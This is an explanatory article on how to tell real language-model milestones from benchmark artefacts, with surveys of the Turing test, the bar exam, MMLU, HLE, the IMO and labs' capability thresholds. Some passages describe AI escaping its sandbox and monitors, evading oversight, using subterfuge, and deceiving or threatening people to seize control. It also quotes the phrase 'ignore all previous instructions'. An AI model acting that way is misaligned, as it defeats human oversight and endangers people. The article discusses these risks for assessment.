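# Milestones language models have passed on the way to superintelligence, and how to tell them from benchmark artefacts

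## What counts as a milestone, and what is a benchmark artefact?

A language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. During the 2020s these models have passed professional exams, held conversations that judges took for human ones, and solved research problems in mathematics. A milestone is a specific achievement that people take as evidence that AI has reached some level of ability. The level that causes the most concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some apparent milestones are benchmark artefacts, meaning results that showed much less than people first thought because the answers were in the model's training data, the grading was flawed, or humans had done more of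 the work than the announcement suggested.

### Models, benchmarks and agents

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its guesses about the next word in an enormous body of text from the web, books and code. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its output, and mathematics or programming problems where software can check the answer and reward success. Both stages affect how to interpret a test score, because the pre-training text may include the test itself and the later training can drill the model in the kind of question the test contains.

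A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. Nobody observes the reasoning directly, so the score's meaning depends on construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Without it, a high score can be irrelevant or misleading.

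Benchmarks are often less valid than their names imply. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, published up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The review also uses AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how a sound exam can make a poor benchmark. AIME forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore does not predict how well it would handle the same problems with larger numbers.

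Many recent results come from agents, which are language models that take many steps towards a goal using tools such as a code runner or a browser. An agent's scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and repeated attempts. For example, the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics that runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think and has separate components for generating, verifying and revising a solution. When such a system succeeds, the success is partly due to the scaffold. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, gives a more extreme example. Language models were at best mediocre at chess at the time, but an agent with internet access could download a chess engine, run it and beat anyone. That agent would be superhuman at chess in one sense,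 but its wins would be evidence that it can find and operate software.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI with the breadth of a human mind, but people don't agree on a more precise definition. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would be able to tell a joke, grease a car, read Shakespeare and "play office politics". The coffee test, proposed later, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

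Kapoor and Narayanan group definitions of AGI by what they refer to. Some, like OpenAI's, refer to AI's effects on the world, which depend on laws, firms and habits as much as on the system. Others refer to a system's internals, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, which nobody can reliably observe. The most common definitions refer to behaviour under controlled conditions. In practice this means benchmark scores, so these definitions have all the weaknesses of the benchmarks.

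The vagueness has had commercial consequences. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI once tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI, and in October 2025 the companies agreed that an expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Six months later they replaced the AGI clause with a fixed date in 2032, according to *Why there is no AGI* by the blogger natlikethat.

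Superintelligence has a firmer meaning, though the word is also used narrowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences that far surpass people in one field and cannot work outside it. *AI as IA* (2025) gives two examples: Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. Neither got most of the way to superintelligence in the broad sense. Any single milestone concerns one domain or a few, so inferring general ability from it always requires further argument.

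### Milestones as evidence

An achievement is evidence of an ability only if it is more likely when the ability is present than when it is absent. Probability theory makes this exact. Write the chance that a model has the ability as odds, so that 20% becomes 1 to 4. After a result comes in, the new odds are

new odds = old odds × P(result, if the ability is present) ÷ P(result, if the ability is absent).

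Suppose a reader gives a model a 20% chance of being able to do original mathematics, and the model then scores 90% on a hard exam. A model with the ability would score that high nine times in ten. If the exam has been on the web for years, a model without the ability might score that high six times in ten by recalling answers. The score is then 1.5 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it, and the reader's 20% should rise to about 27%. If the setters kept the questions secret and a model without the ability would score that high only three times in a hundred, the same score is 30 times as likely from a model with the ability, and the reader's 20% should rise to about 88%.

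A benchmark artefact is a result that comes from features of the test, the training data or the reporting, and that a model could get without the ability the test is meant to measure. The model may still have that ability. A student who saw the exam paper in advance may also know the subject, but their score can no longer show whether they do.

Kapoor and Narayanan use "milestone" more strictly. They argue that the first atomic bomb was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and its effects were immediate. AGI would have neither property, so they don't consider it a milestone. This is a good objection to the idea of a finish line that everyone would notice us crossing. But evidence can accumulate without a finish line, and a result can sharply change how likely some ability seems without changing the economy. Most milestones are evidence only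 about capability, the capacity to solve a specified task. Kapoor and Narayanan rightly distinguish this from power, the ability to change the world, which depends on what people allow a system to do.

The form of a milestone affects how it can mislead. A one-off event, such as the proof of a theorem, produces a result that anyone can examine, but not a success rate. If a developer announces that its model has solved three open problems, the proofs look the same whether the model tried three problems or a thousand.

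A score above a set threshold, such as 90% on an exam, shows how often the model succeeds, and other people can repeat the test. But a published threshold becomes a target, and developers can raise the score by training for the test without making the model more useful.

A change in the world, such as measurably faster research, is the hardest milestone to fake, but it arrives late and has many possible causes. Its absence proves little about a model's ability, because people may not let the model do what the change requires. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that no AI will outperform medical researchers while society sensibly refuses to let it run large experiments on patients.

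### Four questions for a claimed milestone

Four questions help separate a milestone from an artefact. Was the result correct? Was it new to the model? How much of the work did the model do? Does the ability extend beyond the task?

Suppose a railway software company announces that its model has found a method for scheduling trains on a single-track line with the least possible total delay, a problem that had been open for forty years. An outside engineer tries the method on a hundred old timetables, and it improves on every one. That is encouraging, but the claim covers all timetables, so only a proof can establish it. How far a reader can trust the answer depends on how it was checked. A proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, leaves far less room for error than a prose argument read by one referee.

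Suppose the proof holds, but a librarian then finds its method, under another name, in a Czech thesis from 1987 that has been online since 2009. The model may have rediscovered the method or recalled it, and the company cannot easily tell which. Mathematicians designed First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, to reduce this doubt. Entrants had a week to have their models attempt ten research questions, chosen because they were unlikely to be in the training data, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports. Human mathematicians had already solved all ten, but the solutions were not public. Aletheia solved six, according to *AI for Mathematics*. Recall of the solutions cannot explain those six, but the models in the challenge worked with varying degrees of autonomy, so it is unclear how much of the work was done by people and how much by the models.

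In the railway case, the company's logs might show that an engineer chose the problem, suggested treating each passing loop as a queue, and threw away two hundred failed drafts. "AI solves forty-year-old problem" would then be a poor description. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), a real paper, gives a better account of who did what. It opens with a statement that Claude, Anthropic's language model, generated the mathematical ideas, the proofs and the checking code. The human author chose the problems, decided when to abandon them, ran all the computations and caught a substantial number of the model's errors. So the creative work was largely the model's, but nobody has shown that the model would have reached five correct solutions alone. A result can still be important if the model had human help. Someone worried about misuse, for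 example, cares about uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it, and that includes the human's share.

Finally, the engineer asks the same model to schedule a double-track line, then to assign aircraft to airport gates. If it fails at both, the company has a good timetabling method but little evidence of a general planner. If it succeeds at both without new training, the original result was a sign of a broader ability. Failure on these new problems limits what the original result implies but doesn't undo it, whereas if the original result were incorrect, there would be no achievement to explain.

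### The AI effect

People can also err in the opposite direction, by no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. This tendency, called the AI effect, comes partly from how the field has defined itself. Minsky described AI as the science of getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that engineers kept finding ways to do these tasks without general intelligence, and the tasks then stopped counting as AI problems.

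Many tasks count for less as signs of intelligence now that machines can do them. Chess lost much of its standing as a proxy for thought after Deep Blue's win. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, when judges could not reliably tell its typed conversations from a person's. Deni Ellis Béchard notes in Scientific American that the event barely made the news. A friend of Béchard's argued that most people in 1995, shown today's models, would have called their intelligence humanlike.

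Some experimental evidence suggests that news of AI shifts people's standards. Benoît Monin and a colleague, Santoro, had about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rate how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as personality, morality and relationships. The experiment supports the AI effect only indirectly, because participants rated human nature and not the intelligence of any machine. But it suggests that the shift can happen without any new argument about what machines can do.

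Raising the bar is sometimes right, and chess is the clearest case. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", able to tire of chess and ask to talk about poetry. Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* compares that prediction with Deep Blue, which produced moves of extraordinary quality but could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. Hofstadter had assumed that championship chess was nearly impossible without general intelligence. Fast search made it possible, so a system without general intelligence had always been far more likely to reach that level than he had thought, and demoting chess as a milestone corrected the error. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like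 Abilities?* (2017) goes further and calls the moving of goalposts a positive development, because it came with the discovery that machines can imitate some cognitive tasks reasonably well without the understanding that researchers had believed necessary.

Hofstadter later responded differently, objecting that Deep Blue reveals nothing about how people play chess. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asks in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. That is a fair complaint from someone who studies the human mind, but it doesn't address claims about what machines can do, and a system can be dangerous without resembling a person.

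According to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Alan Turing argued in a 1952 radio broadcast that we should not hold machines to a higher or different standard than people. This principle rules out, for example, denying that a model can reason because it sometimes makes mistakes that people also make. But the same exam score can justify a weaker conclusion about a model than about a person, even when the standard for the ability itself is the same. A person who passes a bar exam has usually picked up many other skills, such as judging which facts a client has left out, while a model may pass without them.

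A critic who raises the bar legitimately can name a way the system could have got the result without the ability, and other people can check whether it did. Deep Blue's search was one such way, and having the answer key in the training data is another. A critic who is evading the result names no such way and instead asks for something harder, or for a different property such as consciousness, and would have done so whatever the result. Enthusiasts evade too, by lowering the bar until an existing product clears it, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system to be AGI.

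A model's successes also become harder to explain away as the tasks become newer and more varied. Deep Blue could only play chess, so one narrow explanation covered everything it did. For a single language model that passes law exams, writes working software and proves theorems, a skeptic needs either a separate explanation for each field or one that covers them all, such as that the training data contained all the answers.

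Correction is easiest to tell from evasion when people say beforehand what result would change their minds and which alternative explanations they would need to rule out. AI developers have begun to do something similar by stating in advance which levels of ability, called capability thresholds, will trigger safeguards.

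## Which achievements would signal dangerous general capability?

How general an ability is doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A program that could only design pathogens would be narrow but very dangerous. A model that could do any desk job as well as a mediocre clerk would be general, but a single copy would pose only about as much danger as one such clerk.

*Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's rules for models that could cause severe harm, sets criteria for judging whether an ability is dangerous. Staff track an ability most closely when it meets five conditions: the ability could plausibly lead to the harm; evaluators can measure the ability; the harm is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage; nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021; and the harm is either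 immediate or impossible to remedy. The condition about older tools rules out many alarming demonstrations, since a chatbot that explains how anthrax spreads adds little to what a library offers.

Generality matters because abilities combine. OpenAI gives the example of a model that can both hack and carry out long sequences of actions without direction. Such a model might get past its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the company runs it, and past the software that monitors it. The company could then lose track of every other risk. Skill at AI research is a special case because a model with that skill could speed up the arrival of all the other dangerous abilities.

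### Definitions of AGI as finish lines

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but doesn't say how to measure the work. A system that outperformed people at every desk job but couldn't do physical work might meet the definition if work is measured by wages and fail if it is measured by hours. Which work is valuable also changes. Once software does bookkeeping cheaply, bookkeeping is worth less, and people move to work that software still does badly. So AI could improve for decades while people remained better at most of the work they were still paid to do.

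OpenAI's closest thing to a test of this ability is GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks from across the US economy that hundreds of experts helped to build. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, praises the care that went into GDPval but considers benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. One reason to agree is that a benchmark has to supply each task ready-made, with the relevant files attached, whereas much of a real job consists of working out what the task is and who has the files.

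*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) rates AI systems on performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, a "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult, "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. General systems can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, while narrow ones cannot. AlphaZero, for example, is Superhuman but narrow. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most tasks, but the paper contains no fixed list of tasks. A model that was Expert at programming and Emerging at organising a conference could therefore get either rating, depending on who chose the tasks. The paper also rates autonomy separately, because the same model is riskier as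 an unsupervised agent than as a tool that someone checks.

Dan Hendrycks and co-authors tried to supply the missing list in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they divide that into ten abilities worth 10% each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
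- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

A system passes at 100%. Lower scores are hard to interpret, and models have scored very unevenly across the ten abilities. A model that could store no new memories could still reach 90%, even though it could not learn a job by doing it. The cap of 10% per ability also makes the total less useful for judging danger. A model that proves famous open conjectures scores no higher in mathematics than one that matches a well-educated adult, so the total cannot show superhuman ability in any field.

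### Self-sufficient AI

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about a more concrete milestone, self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could keep increasing their own population if every human died. The systems would have to run the whole industrial chain that keeps them going, including mining quartz, making chips, repairing power stations, and building the robots that do all of this. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks this is nearly imminent. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks it may never happen. Two people could agree that today's models are "fairly general" and easily miss a disagreement this large.

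Self-sufficiency is a milestone directly linked to the danger of AI systems killing everyone. A system that cared about its own survival would have to become self-sufficient before doing so, because until then it would depend on people for electricity.

Self-sufficiency could come too late to serve as an alarm, though. AI systems might take control of governments while they still needed people to maintain the power grid, and they could pay, deceive or threaten those people into doing it. Nobody can run a decisive test of self-sufficiency either, so there would probably be a long period in which people still did scattered jobs along the chain and nobody knew whether machines could take over those jobs. Like other changes in the world, the milestone also depends on what people let AI do as well as on its ability.

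### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

The capability thresholds that AI developers publish are narrower than any definition of AGI, and reaching one has consequences. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at its "High" level, and during development too for one at its "Critical" level. At the "Critical" level, it also undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if it is acting alone, because the world might be less safe if one company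 paused while others continued.

Anthropic's framework took effect in July 2026, Google's dates from April 2026, and OpenAI's dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company announced a rewrite in August because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The table paraphrases the thresholds in three areas.

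| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (with chemistry) | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons. New weapons: can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without people. | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The level also covers radiological and nuclear threats. |
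| Computer security | No threshold. | High: automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal. | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons linked to automation. | High: worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. | Acceleration: AI use has made progress substantially faster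 than historical rates. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. |

In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI distinguish between spreading an existing danger to more people and creating a new one, a distinction that Google's single critical level does not make. For new weapons, Anthropic means harm at least comparable to COVID-19. It imagines a team of attackers that has millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes, but lacks an expert who is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. The model would have to take that expert's place from designing the biological agent to spreading it.

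All three companies measure a model's help against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with the best models of 2023. If they compared each model with the previous one, every release might add only a little, and models could become very dangerous without any release crossing a threshold.

OpenAI's risk threshold for computer security describes what a model can do, while Google's describes the harm that would follow. OpenAI's is easier to test, because evaluators can give a model well-defended software and see whether it breaks in. Estimating Google's "additional expected harm" requires guessing who would attack, how often, and how well defenders would respond. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announces the first model the company has placed at the Critical level.

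Anthropic and Google also have thresholds for models that might work against their developers. Google tracks whether a model can understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Anthropic asks whether people rely heavily on a model that has extensive access to sensitive systems and a moderate capacity for subterfuge. A model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without becoming more capable, because staff gave it more access.

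These thresholds are less definite than they look. They depend heavily on words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully", and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed one. The company stopped relying on preset tests in 2024 because they can miss new risks or trigger a warning too early. That reason is sensible, but the change gives Anthropic a lot of discretion in judging its own product.

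### Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the most detailed attempt to say what the start of runaway progress would look like. There are two ways to cross it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

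- **Rate.** Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them, sustained over at least three generations of models.
- **Cause.** It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to AI automating research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The link must be such that, if the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

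Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, which is equivalent to 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81 times, so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in a year, rather than 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

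Because progress must beat both rates, AI could double its speed without crossing the threshold. Suppose the fastest sustained growth before AI contributed much was 9-fold a year, and good ideas have since become so scarce that people working without AI would now manage only 3-fold a year. AI tools keep growth at 9-fold. People alone would need two years to achieve that (3 × 3 = 9), so AI has doubled the speed of progress compared with what they would manage without it. But progress is no faster than it used to be, so the threshold remains uncrossed. Anthropic settled this case in the July 2026 revision, reasoning that a steady trend held up by AI may well stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the onset of self-reinforcing growth. The company also admits that this onset "has proven difficult to operationalize".

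A developer would reach OpenAI's Critical level with either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 pace. On speed alone, a developer could therefore meet Anthropic's definition long before OpenAI's. Google puts no number on "substantially". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold.

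### What makes a good milestone

A good milestone is clear enough that people can check it without much argument. It marks either progress in an important ability or a real effect on the world. It concerns what people want to know about, rather than a proxy that happens to accompany it in humans. It also has no degenerate solutions, which are flukes or tricks that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose.

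Trivial ways to meet a milestone are easy to overlook in advance. In 1984, a program called Racter met the seemingly demanding milestone "a computer writes a published book" with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of whimsical near-nonsense that was interesting mainly because a computer had written it. Similarly, a bot that corrects spelling mistakes in documentation would meet the milestone "an AI contributes to public software without supervision", even though that sounds like a step towards self-improving AI.

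Proxies fail for a different reason, which is that a system can have the skill being tested without the other skills that usually accompany it in people. For example, driving examiners ask learners to reverse into a parking space because a person who can do it has usually spent many hours at the wheel and learned to read traffic and anticipate pedestrians. A car with automatic parking can do the manoeuvre perfectly but may be unable to recognise a red light.

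A short exam can predict a great deal about a person because people have similar brains and learn in similar ways, and those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A language model acquires its skills differently, from far more text than anyone could read and from heavy practice on problems that software can grade, so its skills may not go together as they do in people. Exams make the problem worse because they usually supply all the relevant facts and ask for a short answer, so a candidate can pass without having to, for example, remember a case for six months.

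The mismatch between human and model abilities can also hide danger. A person who couldn't read a wall clock probably couldn't hack a bank, but a model might fail at reading clocks and still be very good at finding security flaws. Its failures at simple tasks therefore offer little reassurance that it is safe. This is a good reason to define thresholds by the dangerous ability itself, without waiting for a model to become generally humanlike.

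The ten-ability score of Hendrycks and co-authors is clear, since evaluators can give the tests and add up the results, but it does worse on the other criteria. Reaching 100% has no particular effect in the world. The ten abilities come from a theory that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together in people, so the score relies on groupings of skills that may not hold in a model. A developer can also inflate the score by drilling a model on each kind of question, or by giving it a search tool that covers for a missing memory. The score is useful as a profile of strengths and weaknesses, but it is poor evidence of danger.

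Anthropic's dramatic acceleration has nearly the opposite faults. It is highly consequential, and it concerns the feared event itself, so there is little danger of mistaking an exam skill for research ability. But it is hard to check, because someone has to put AI's overall capabilities on a single scale, estimate how fast they would have improved without AI's help, and judge whether automation plausibly explains the difference. A fluke could also meet the definition, such as one lucky training method that doubles the rate for a few months. Anthropic doesn't specify how long the doubling must last, though it does specify how long the earlier rate must have lasted. Only the requirement that further acceleration seem likely guards against a temporary burst.

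## Which exams and imitation tests have language models passed?

By December 2026 language models had passed most of the tests that people once treated as markers of human-level intelligence. They had fooled judges in the Turing test, passed law and science exams, earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved puzzles designed to be unsolvable by memorisation. None of these tests is designed to measure the dangerous abilities in developers' safety frameworks, so the value of each pass as evidence depends on which abilities the test requires.

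### The Turing test

In the game Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then picks which one is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first robust pass in this three-party form. In 2024, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time in an easier form, where the judge talks to only one partner.

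The two researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Judges had five minutes to text with both partners before choosing. The 1,023 games analysed had a median length of eight messages. The table shows the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, which would be 50% if judges guessed at random.

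| System | With the persona prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | Not applicable | 23% |

The persona prompt told the model to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who rarely writes more than five words, never ends a message with a full stop and knows little about the world. The plain prompt gave the model background information, such as recent news, and told it to convince the judge that it was human. Jones and Bergen picked the persona because it did best in a trial of five prompts and seven models.

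The pass depended heavily on the persona. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges. GPT-4o never received the persona, so the gap between its 21% and GPT-4.5's 73% doesn't show how much the models themselves had improved. Jones and Bergen call the question of whether the credit belongs to the model or the prompt's writers "a distinction without a difference", partly because a developer could train the persona into the model. The distinction matters for judging the model's own ability, though not for assessing the risk of fraud, since a fraudster can write a prompt too. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 had to work out for itself how to seem human, and the undergraduates picked it as the human only 28% of the time.

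A perfect imitation of a person would win half its games, but GPT-4.5 won 73%, so its persona matched the judges' idea of a human better than the real humans did. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges said something bizarre or tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few judges did this. Some judges took ELIZA for the human because they thought no AI would be so rude.

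Judges also tended to be right when they decided a partner was human because it didn't know something. A model therefore has to hide much of its knowledge to pass, so the Turing test is useless for detecting superintelligence. It is better evidence that models can deceive strangers in short chats. However, the judges had no financial incentive to be accurate, and experts with more time might do better.

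### The bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers. The percentile was disputed because it depends heavily on the comparison group. It came from a comparison with people who sat the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had failed the main exam the previous July and so scored worse than typical candidates.

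Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, estimated where the same score would fall in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | Not given |
| July candidates | Just under 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 15th |

Martínez also questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. The researchers rejected the new estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, which gives GPT-4's score as 297. That score was enough to pass in every state that uses the exam (Tech Brew, 2024).

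GPT-4's score and the pass mark are enough to show whether it could meet the written standard for a licence, and the last row is the better basis for comparing it with lawyers. The 90th percentile is a poor guide to either. In the last row, GPT-4 looks average overall and weak at essays, and writing is closer to a lawyer's daily work than answering multiple-choice questions.

### Knowledge exams and wrong answer keys

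MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Within another year several models were close to 90%, and MMLU was saturated, meaning that top models scored too high for the benchmark to separate them. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has ten answer options instead of four and leaves out the trivial questions, according to LLM Stats.

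*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained an error. Among the virology questions checked, 57% did. Differences of a point or two between leading models therefore meant very little.

GPQA, from 2023, is a set of 448 harder questions in biology, physics and chemistry, meant to be difficult to answer by searching the web. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and by the end of 2025 the best models scored above 90% on its most carefully checked subset. Experts who had or were studying for doctorates scored 65% on the full set. This score may understate their knowledge, because the answer key may be wrong where an expert disagrees with it.

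Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was an attempt to make an academic exam that models would not quickly master. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025 with 2,500 questions from specialists around the world. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, and human experts then reviewed those in two rounds. The best models scored below 10% at launch, but choosing questions this way made low scores almost inevitable.

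That selection also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with nearly all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%, and the human reviewers have to find them.

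Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) seems to contain many errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of its answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's organisers partly replicated the finding. *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a corrected version and sets aside questions whose answers are still in dispute. In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on it, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. Scores on the 2025 question set started under 10%, but the two sets differ, so the rise is only a rough guide to progress.

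Errors in an answer key also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 10% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%. A model that scores much higher has probably learned the key's mistakes, which suggests that the answers were in its training data.

### The mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) avoids two of these weaknesses. Its six problems are new each year, and graders read whole proofs instead of comparing a final answer with a key. Contestants must be under 20, and the maximum score is 42 points. In 2024, Google's systems reached the silver-medal standard by solving four problems, but took two to three days to do so.

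In July 2025, general language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), reaching the gold-medal standard. According to GDN Online, IMO graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists to mark its own. Dawn reported that Google's official score was 35 points. About 10% of the human contestants won gold, and five had perfect scores.

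People disagreed about how large a step this was. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found that the best publicly available models scored slightly under 40% on the same problems. But Epoch AI argued that the gold medals had been foreseeable. Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved one of the problems in its best of four attempts, and earlier models had shown much of the skill needed for others. On this view, the labs had made an existing ability more reliable.

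The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored the full 42 marks at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, which only seven of the 666 human contestants did. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that the organisers graded the solutions. Deedy Das, an investor, reported that four leading models also scored 42 when he gave them the problems himself.

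Gold-level performance had also become cheap. For *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the coding-agent company Cline ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems with blind grading. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents.

These results are good evidence that models can find and write original proofs, because the solutions could not have been in the training data. But the setters choose problems that a talented teenager can solve in a few hours. Each problem is guaranteed to have a solution of manageable length, and contestants don't have to decide which questions are worth asking.

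### ARC-AGI

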